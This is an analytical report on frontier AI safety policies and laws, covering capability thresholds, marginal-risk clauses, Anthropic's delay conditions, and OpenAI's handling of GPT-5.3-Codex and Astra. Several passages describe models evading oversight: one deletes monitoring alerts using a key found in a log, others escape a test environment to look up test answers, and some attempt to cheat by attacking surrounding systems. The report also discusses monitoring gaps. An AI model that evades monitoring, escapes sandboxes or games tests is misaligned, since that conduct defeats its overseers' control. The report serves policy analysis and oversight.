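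| OpenAI, criteria for tracking a risk | Plausible; measurable; severe; net new; fifth criterion | Fifth criterion: instantaneous or irremediable |
| Meta (2025), stop development | Uniquely enables a scenario; potentially catastrophic; Meta cannot mitigate it | Any one of Meta's scenarios |
| Google DeepMind (2025), weapons | Low to medium resources; reference scenario; additional expected harm; severe scale | Any one reference scenario |
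| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significant help; basic background; create or obtain; deploy; catastrophic potential | Create or obtain; chemical or biological |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced team; start to finish; replaces a rare specialist; as bad as COVID-19 | Chemical or biological |
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Route 1: replaces all research staff; competitive cost. Route 2: double both baseline rates; plausibly due to automation; further acceleration likely | Route 1 or route 2; observed or expected |

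OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology joins alternatives with "or", so a model can meet it in more than one way. A model can meet the High threshold in only one way, and that threshold is the most likely to matter in practice because a model will normally reach it first.

### Fixed and moving baselines

The baseline conditions in these policies use comparisons with a fixed date, with existing tools (as in "net new"), or with rivals' models. For fixed dates, OpenAI uses 2021 for weapons and 2024 for AI self-improvement, and Anthropic uses 2023 for novel weapons. A fixed date doesn't change as AI improves, but the other two baselines can, depending on what the drafters allow to count as an existing tool.

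A moving baseline can prevent a trigger from ever applying. Suppose a novice with 2021 tools has a 2% chance of making a weapon, and a company promises safeguards for any model that adds at least 10 percentage points. Six models then come out, from the same company or several, each slightly better than the last.

| Model | Novice's chance of success | Points added to 2021 tools | Points added to the best earlier tool |
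|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 8% | 6 | 3 |
| Third | 11% | 9 | 3 |
| Fourth | 14% | 12 | 3 |
| Fifth | 17% | 15 | 3 |
| Sixth | 20% | 18 | 3 |

The promise applies from the fourth model onwards with the 2021 baseline but never with the moving baseline, even though novices are now ten times as likely to succeed as in 2021. This can happen even if each company measures honestly and correctly reports that its model adds only three points. With the moving baseline, only a sudden jump would trigger the promise, so more frequent releases make the problem worse by dividing the same progress into smaller steps.

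Anthropic's rules require it to publish an extra risk analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed. This baseline moves as Anthropic analyses more models, so a series of small improvements might never meet the condition. The rules partly address this by also requiring a general report on its models' risks every three to six months, whether or not any model has met the condition.

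Fixed baseline dates also cause problems. Testing whether a model helps more than the tools of 2021 requires a comparison group that uses only those tools, which is hard to arrange in 2026 because ordinary search engines and office software have AI built in. Advances unrelated to AI can also distort the comparison: if researchers publish a new laboratory method in 2025, a model that only explains it will look more helpful against a 2021 baseline than it really is. And once every new model exceeds the threshold, the threshold no longer distinguishes between them, although that is the correct result if they are all dangerous.

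California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to exclude risks from information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. The exclusion therefore applies if the information is in a textbook, but not if it is available only from a competitor's chatbot.

### Marginal-risk clauses

A marginal-risk clause lets a company do less because others are already creating the danger. It applies after a duty has arisen, whereas a baseline inside a threshold affects whether the duty arises at all. OpenAI's clause allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep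 its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

This conjunctive exemption requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, in an attempt to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". The requirement may do little to prevent one. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 80 out of 100 and a reckless rival's scored 20, OpenAI could drop to 21 and still meet it. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase is a stronger restraint, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. A separate part of the framework also lists the risk from other companies' models among the factors that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, but without requiring a public acknowledgement or safeguards more protective than the rival's.

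Anthropic's approach is mainly procedural. It must explain its decision when it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The explanation must cover how its models compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about other companies plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both explicitly approve the report. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms. Google DeepMind was vaguer in its February 2025 framework, warning that it might not adopt the measures unless other developers adopted similar ones.

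The argument for marginal risk is serious, and it may be right about the effect of one company's decision. If terrorists can already download an unguarded model, a company that withholds a similar one protects hardly anyone and deprives legitimate users of something useful. But every company after the first can truthfully make the same argument. Five companies could drop their safeguards in turn, with each of the last four adding almost nothing to the danger, and none could then reduce it much by restoring its own safeguards alone. Anthropic defines marginal analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but the companies could together avoid risks that Anthropic may be unable to avoid alone.

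### When Anthropic would still delay

Competitors now also affect whether Anthropic promises to stop. Anthropic presented version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The commitment to stop applied when a model had a dangerous capability and the safeguards were inadequate. The research organisation GovAI similarly writes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that, under the original policy, Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

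Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the stronger safeguards are industry recommendations, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

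The old promise was less absolute than many people thought. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. Arguably, the condition about competitors was already a possible reason to rewrite the policy, and version 3.0 moved it into the trigger.

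Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy describes two scenarios, both of which depend on what Anthropic calls a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated R&D. Press reports in February said that Anthropic would delay development only if it both led the field and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. That fairly summarizes one scenario but omits the other.

In the first scenario, Anthropic has a highly capable model or will have one imminently, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then match or exceed those competitors' overall protection for its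 own highly capable models, and delay until it can. In the third, a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost. This calls for significant effort but not necessarily a delay.

Neither of the first two scenarios covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, so Anthropic has made no promise to delay in that case. It left the case out deliberately, because that situation prompted the change. As a result, the least careful company in the race can release Anthropic from its promise. The second scenario also becomes harder to meet as the field grows, because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were four such competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each, it would have a 41% chance of obtaining it for all four.

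Missing evidence can count for or against a delay, depending on the condition. In the first scenario, the duty applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence about competitors, who keep their unreleased models secret, so missing evidence counts against a delay. Once the duty applies, missing evidence favours delay, because Anthropic has to show that the risk is contained. That is stricter than the press summary, under which somebody would have to find that the risk was significant. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its judgment.

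Complying with the first duty can also end it. Anthropic must delay only while it believes it has a significant lead, and a delay gives competitors time to catch up. If its lead were six months and a convincing safety argument would take a year, the duty would probably lapse after about six months, before the argument was ready.

The question of whether Anthropic met the first condition arose in November 2026. Zinner reports that Anthropic told investors in a filing of 10 November that it had met the automated R&D threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the second route to the threshold concerns the company's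 pace of progress, not any one model. The scenarios, however, refer to a "highly capable" *model*. Whether Anthropic "will imminently develop" one depends on which future models it had in mind and when it expects them, and Anthropic specified neither in the filing.

On 30 November Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the purpose was to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release. The pause was probably voluntary and not the result of either scenario. Anthropic had made clear in April,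 in version 3.1 of its policy, that it could pause even when the policy did not require it, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the pause, has a section on the company's voluntary actions. A company can still pause when a trigger is unmet, but it is then free to reverse that decision.

### What the laws combine

A law has to define which developers it covers before any rule about dangerous capabilities can apply. Under SB 53, developers that meet the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold have only lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model and reporting serious incidents. The revenue threshold spares small firms the cost of compliance, but a developer's revenue doesn't determine how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions from investors and no product could train a model as powerful as any on the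 market without having to publish a framework.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, ended up with nearly the same test as California's law. The version the legislature passed covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models trained on a frontier model's output, a technique called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Without this second condition, a developer could have avoided the law by copying most of a large model's abilities into one that cost much less to train. Amendments agreed at the time of signing brought the Act into line with California's law, with a revenue threshold of $500 million. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

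The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk. It can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk, but without evidence the duties remain, as with the exemptions in the previous section. The European Commission can also designate a model below the figure, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users, so training with slightly less compute does not necessarily avoid the duties.

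The AI Act also uses a moving baseline, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. An older model can therefore stop meeting the definition when newer models overtake it, even if it is no safer than before. The comparison doesn't cause this problem for the newest models, which concern regulators most, because the most advanced model always matches itself.

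### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a second document to meet their legal obligations. Anthropic says it wants its Responsible Scaling Policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and it handles other legal requirements separately. In the policy, "catastrophic" refers to harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and Anthropic expressly declines to adopt any statutory definition. Anthropic addresses SB 53's much lower threshold in a Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025.

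OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) presents it as an explanation of how the company's practices fit the California Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the company, the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond current law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is broader in one respect, because it sets risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. OpenAI had removed nuclear weapons and persuasion from its tracked categories a year earlier because they did not meet all five of its criteria.

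California's power to enforce a promise could depend on which of the two documents contains it. If a developer publishes the compliance document as its SB 53 framework, the Act's penalty applies to the thresholds in that document. For a broken promise in the voluntary policy, the Attorney General might need other grounds, such as the Act's ban on misleading statements or the state's unfair-competition law.

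## What happened when OpenAI's models reached its cyber thresholds?

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and for the first time treated one of its models as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with it, says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold but could not rule it out, because the model had passed all three of the company's cyber tests. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that it had to apply those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

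Six months later another model, Astra, reached the higher level, Critical, at which the framework calls for a halt in development. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra but does not appear to have stopped it, and it restarted a large training run four days before announcing that Astra met the threshold.

### What the framework asks for at High

OpenAI's table of thresholds has columns for the capability, the harm that could follow and the safeguards. For a High cyber model, the safeguards column lists strong security controls and, before outsiders get access, protections against misuse. For large-scale internal deployment, it also lists "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", though nothing in the column mentions autonomy. A misaligned model pursues something its developers did not intend, so these safeguards protect OpenAI from its own model rather than from criminals who use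 it.

The words "in conjunction with" are in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. The first concern there is that a High model would let attackers automate and multiply existing kinds of cyberattack. The second is that a model could get past OpenAI's monitoring and its sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which it runs its models. In conjunction with long-range autonomy, such a model could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk.

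A second table, which covers the research categories, has an entry for long-range autonomy. Its "potential response" is to require a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any tracked category.

In the February system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. A reader could think any internal deployment of a High cyber model required the safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability and long-range autonomy occurred together, and that it would make this more explicit in future versions.

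According to the card, OpenAI had for five months been monitoring how its staff used its coding models, but it reviewed the activity afterwards and could not interrupt it. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring did not prevent harm in the way a safeguards report on internal deployment would require. If the duty applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had probably not met it.

The condition about large-scale internal use was probably met. OpenAI's developers said the Codex team had used early versions of the model to debug its own training and manage its deployment. The company's public defence relied on autonomy, not the scale of use.

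### Which reading fits the text better?

Several outsiders rejected the claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* and concluded that OpenAI had violated its framework. He reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had looked into the company's explanations and found them unconvincing.

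The critics have a good argument based on the safeguards column. Its entry on misalignment already contains one condition, large-scale internal deployment, so the drafters could have included autonomy as a condition too, but they did not.

A later passage in the framework supports the critics more strongly. OpenAI lists five claims that it could use, alone or together, to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. One is that the model lacks the capability to act autonomously, and OpenAI suggests long-range autonomy evaluations as evidence. OpenAI would have little reason to list this claim if it owed no misalignment safeguards at all for a model that lacked autonomy. The more natural reading is that the duty covers every High cyber model in large-scale internal use, and OpenAI can satisfy it by showing that the model cannot act alone. If evidence about autonomy were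 missing, the duty would still apply, as it does under an exemption.

OpenAI's reading also has support in the text. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and under the framework OpenAI chooses safeguards by first identifying the plausible ways harm could arise in the proposed deployment, then finding safeguards for each. If a misaligned model is dangerous only when it can act alone for long periods, a model without that ability doesn't pose that danger. The risk column would then describe when a safeguard is needed as well as why.

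However, the same process ends in a written safeguards report, which must match each danger to its safeguards and note any limitations. The Safety Advisory Group then assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. So even if OpenAI was free to conclude that a misaligned GPT-5.3-Codex could do little harm, the framework arguably required it to support that conclusion with evidence in a report.

The second table supports the critics less than it first appears to. Read alone, the sentence about a misalignment report covers every model that is High in any capability, but it appears in the row for long-range autonomy, and the responses in that table mostly seem to presuppose that OpenAI has found the capability listed. The row on undermining safeguards, for example, refers to "the discovered capability". The broad reading would also have required a misalignment report for every model that OpenAI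 treated as High in biology, beginning with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. OpenAI may have broken its rule that often, but the drafters more likely meant something narrower.

Zach Stein-Perlman, an outside critic of OpenAI, noticed the problem on the day the company published version 2, in April 2025, long before anyone had a stake in the answer. He wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that High cyber capability "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. In a footnote he added that the safeguards might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and that this was "not clear". The same post calls OpenAI very untrustworthy on AI safety.

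His post is good evidence that the wording was ambiguous, and that OpenAI did not invent its reading after the fact to excuse a particular model. But he leaned towards the reading that the critics later adopted. On balance the text favours the critics' reading, mainly because of the list of claims, though not so clearly that OpenAI's reading must be insincere.

The timing is harder to defend. In November 2025, OpenAI predicted in the system card for an earlier model, *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, that its models would cross the High cyber threshold in the near future. In December, it said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. It therefore had at least two months to review the row of the table that it expected to apply next. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them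 before the release.

OpenAI put its clarification in the system card and did not edit the framework. This could matter under California's SB 53, which requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification. If the clarification only explained what the text had always meant, that requirement did not apply.

### Could GPT-5.3-Codex act on its own?

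Long-range autonomy overlaps with the High threshold, since one of the two ways to reach High in cybersecurity is to automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. A model that can do that must come close to long-range autonomy. The definitions still differ, for instance because long-range autonomy includes tricking people when an attack requires it, and because some attacks are short.

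OpenAI wrote in the card that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate whole operations at the High level. That ability is very like long-range autonomy, so OpenAI had in effect not ruled that out either. The other route to High, automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws, overlaps much less with long-range autonomy. A model could do this very well in short bursts, with a person choosing each target. The autonomy condition matters most for models like this.

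An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Some outside testing supports this claim. A near-final version solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios it was given by Irregular, a security firm. In Irregular's other tests, the model sometimes stopped before solving a challenge, often because it had given up or asked for hints against instructions, and the testers had to tell it to continue.

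Other testers saw much more persistence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, used the model to look for unknown flaws in real software. CAISI found that the model was still making meaningful progress and finding new results after "tens of hours of analysis" and at least 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. It kept going by repeatedly condensing its earlier work to make room for more. This is strong evidence that the model could stay on task, but weaker evidence that it could work independently, because CAISI's experts were involved and it is unclear from the card how much they directed the work. Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack.

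OpenAI's own results also support this. It wrote in the card that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise the model set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, used it to get into the system that collected the alerts, deleted them and completed the task. OpenAI had not planned for that solution. The model was playing an attacker, so the exercise is weak evidence of how it would behave in ordinary work. But it does show that the model could get around monitoring, the ability that the risk column pairs with long-range autonomy.

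Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models, averaging 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. The model rarely deceived anyone unprompted. The sabotage tasks were short, and Apollo had told the model to commit the sabotage, so they did not test long-range autonomy. Still, Apollo warned that the results might reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to do harm, as OpenAI's argument about autonomy did.

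The larger problem is that OpenAI had no good way to measure the condition it relied on. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said that the company was working on advanced evaluations for its research categories, including long-range autonomy. Ten months later, OpenAI admitted that it had neither robust evaluations nor a settled threshold for long-range autonomy, and said it "had to lean on proxy evaluations". It named one, Terminal-Bench, which tests models on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on version 2.0, up from 64% for its predecessor. Without a settled threshold, nobody outside the company could say what score would have counted as autonomous.

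The Midas Project also said that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had linked autonomy to cyber risk two months before the release, when it said that its recent gains in cyber capability came particularly from models' ability to work autonomously for longer, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

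None of this proves that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, and Irregular's results suggest that it may not have. But OpenAI had not ruled it out, and Mowshowitz argued that this was enough to require the safeguards even if OpenAI was right about the wording. OpenAI had treated the cyber threshold as reached because it could not rule that out, but it treated the autonomy condition as unmet because nobody had shown that it was met.

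| Reading | Conditions for the safeguards | Result if autonomy is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The critics' | High cyber; large-scale internal use | Safeguards required |
| OpenAI's, as it applied it | High cyber; large-scale internal use; long-range autonomy | Safeguards not required |
| OpenAI's, with a cannot-rule-out rule for each condition | High cyber; large-scale internal use; long-range autonomy | Safeguards required |

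Under the third reading, the autonomy condition would be meaningless until a company built an adequate test, because the company could not rule anything out without one. But the company would have a reason to build the test, since the result might release it from the duty. OpenAI's approach gave it a reason not to build one, since a good test could only have added to its obligations.

### California's response

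OpenAI released the model five weeks after SB 53 took effect, and the Midas Project alleged that the company had broken the law by not following its own framework. OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident in its compliance. The Attorney General's office said that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on any investigation or confirm or deny that one existed.

The Attorney General's November suit is about the Hugging Face incident, not the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. It accuses OpenAI of breaking "internal policies," which could include the Preparedness Framework. But because the suit's caption cites the unfair-competition and nuisance statutes, a court could decide the case without ruling on what the autonomy clause means. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that no independent body exists to settle such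 disputes before a model ships.

Even a successful case over GPT-5.3-Codex might have changed little. Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI might owe millions of dollars, but that avoiding fines of this size would not be worth delaying the release by a day. He also thought the law gave companies an awkward incentive to promise and disclose less, because it would punish OpenAI for making a good commitment and being honest about not meeting it.

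OpenAI has since promised less in the document that the law covers. In May it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says is its framework under the California Act. The second of the framework's three cyber tiers repeats the wording of the High threshold but adds the condition that the model gives substantial help "to small organizations". The third tier repeats the Critical threshold. OpenAI does not commit to misalignment safeguards at the second tier or to a halt in development at the third. It promises more generally not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It also writes that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", which might allow the Attorney General to invoke the older one. Otherwise, the clause at the centre of the February dispute is now only in a voluntary document.

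### Autonomy after the Hugging Face incident

Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face. They used a previously unknown flaw to get from their test environment to the internet, where they sought the answers to the test they were taking. They reportedly worked on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*). Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

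This case was harder for OpenAI than February's because both of the conditions it said it had intended seem to have been met. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, and the model had now taken part in a long attack without human direction. But the safeguards have a third condition, "large-scale internal deployment", and the models were taking a test. The framework does not define that phrase, so OpenAI could argue that an evaluation is not a deployment.

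OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had concentrated on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model that escaped was not being monitored because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI later reported that, judging by retrospective tests, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident.

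The incident shows the danger of making safeguards depend on a judgement that a model is not yet autonomous. If the judgement is wrong, the company may learn of its mistake only when the model acts, with no safeguards to stop it. What happened does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, could have caused a similar incident.

### What the Critical clause promises

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws (zero-days) and develop working exploits for them without human intervention, "of all severity levels" and in many hardened, real-world critical systems. The second is that it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

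Each route joins several conditions with "and", and the July incident showed how much room for interpretation they leave. Calvin, Johnston and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network all told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached Critical, or that OpenAI needed to explain why they had not. Johnston added that OpenAI could disagree on the grounds that the flaws the models exploited might not have covered "all severity levels", if the threshold requires the most serious kind, such as one that gives control over the core of an operating system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about Critical. In August it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

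Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards" that would meet a Critical standard. Read alone, this clause would allow OpenAI to resume development after specifying the safeguards but before putting them in place.

The framework also requires a Critical model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. So a specification ends the halt, but development can then continue only with safeguards that OpenAI judges sufficient.

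OpenAI also has to write the standard that ends the halt. An appendix describes safeguards and security controls for High models, but there is no equivalent for Critical models. If OpenAI wrote that standard before any model reached the threshold, the halt would never take effect. That might be the best outcome, since the clause is presumably meant to keep OpenAI from going ahead unprepared. In 2025 the company expected, but did not promise, to update the framework before it had a Critical model, and it seems not to have done so in time for Astra.

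### Astra, August to September 2026

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached Critical. It had concluded this the night before from internal tests and expert opinion. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was introducing stricter security controls and pausing internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet them, but it did not announce a complete halt. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

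| Date | OpenAI's view of Astra | Development |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Pauses activities that do not meet the new security controls |
| 18 August | May be Critical | Some Astra training and testing continues; many workloads and the largest planned training run stay on hold |
| 28 August | No new announcement | Restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | Meets Critical | Holds back only some smaller experimental runs; judges safeguards sufficient for release |

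Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends partly on when the halt should have begun. The clause applies to a model that has reached Critical, and on 7 August OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might have. But OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because the model might have reached that threshold. It also wrote in its May framework that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. If it had done the same with Astra, the halt would have begun on 7 August.

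The required halt might also have ended on 7 August. The announcement listed the new controls, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and better protection for the model's weights. OpenAI could call that list a specification, although it did not say there that the controls met a Critical standard. On this view, the required halt lasted no time, and OpenAI could choose how much work to pause, provided that the safeguards on the remaining work were sufficient.

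By the time OpenAI formally placed Astra at Critical, the classification had little practical importance. The Critical clause was written to stop development, but when OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, it also judged the model's safeguards good enough for release.

OpenAI did more than the word "specified" required. It said that it restarted the large run only after the new requirements "were put in place", not as soon as they were written. The new monitoring also added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the Critical clause. OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face incident, and it might have delayed the large run for the same reason.

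OpenAI also did not use every condition in the threshold to avoid a Critical rating. As evidence that Astra was Critical, it reported that the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and escaped the browser's sandbox to run commands on the computer. Astra had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's privileges to full control. These results are serious, but OpenAI could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems. It accepted that the threshold had been met, which suggests that it does not always choose the least burdensome reading.

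OpenAI based its case for release on new safeguards against both criminals and the model itself. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests when it ran without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI also planned to add monitoring that could stop unauthorized actions and to limit Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI produced all of these results itself and also decided that they were sufficient. It then released the model, and in November it introduced a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

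### The rewrite

On 18 August, between the two announcements about Astra, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and would revise the document. It cited Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for tightening its safeguards. Axios described the revision as a rewrite of rules that mostly dated from 2023. No new version seems to have appeared by early December.

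It is therefore unknown whether the autonomy condition will survive. In February OpenAI promised to make it more explicit, but the rules the company adopted in August do not depend on the condition. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. Staff no longer have to decide whether a model has long-range autonomy before they monitor it, and the rules now cover an evaluation like the one in July whether or not it counts as a deployment.

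If OpenAI writes the February reading into the new framework, its published promise will be narrower than its current practice. It could then, without breaking the framework, relax its monitoring of a High model that it judged not to be autonomous. Until OpenAI publishes something, version 2 remains as ambiguous as it was when GPT-5.3-Codex was released.

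## How can test results keep a model below a threshold?

Companies decide whether a model has reached a threshold mainly by testing it. Somebody has to choose the tests, set a pass mark for each, and decide how many the model must pass. Each of these choices can add a condition that isn't in the published policy.

### OpenAI's three cyber tests

A model can reach OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity either by automating whole attacks or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws, but OpenAI's tests required three conditions to be met together. In the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it had analysed past incidents of severe harm by either route and found that all of them had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. It linked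 one test to each skill.

- **Professional hacking puzzles.** The model must find and exploit weaknesses in a program or system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.
- **CVE-Bench.** This public benchmark asks the model to find and exploit real flaws in web applications.
- **Cyber Range.** The model must plan and complete a multi-step attack on a simulated network.

OpenAI called excelling on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because each has limitations. The puzzles follow pre-scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks have no active defenders and fewer distractions than real ones. These limitations are good reasons to doubt that a model that passes is High, but they give no reason to think that a model that fails is safe. For example, a model that is poor at attacking web applications could fail CVE-Bench and stay below High even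 if it is excellent at attacking operating systems, whose flaws OpenAI considers more broadly useful to attackers.

The analysis of past incidents is a better argument for requiring all three skills, but a criminal who already has two may need a model only for the third.

Consistency is the most doubtful requirement. OpenAI reasons that mistakes make an attack more expensive and easier to detect, which is true of an attack on a live network. But an attacker looking for flaws in downloadable software can work on a private copy, where failed attempts alert nobody. If a model finds a working exploit in 20% of independent attempts, it has an 89% chance of finding at least one in ten attempts. OpenAI required consistency for both routes to High, though it is part of the danger on the first and often only evidence of danger on the second.

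### From 87% to 90%

OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025 and judged it below High. Seven weeks later, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because that model had passed all three tests.

| Test | How OpenAI scored it | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking puzzles | At least one success in 12 attempts | Equal | Equal |
| CVE-Bench | Success on a single attempt, averaged over three runs | 87% | 90% |
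| Cyber Range, 15 scenarios | At least one success in 16 attempts | 53% | 80% |

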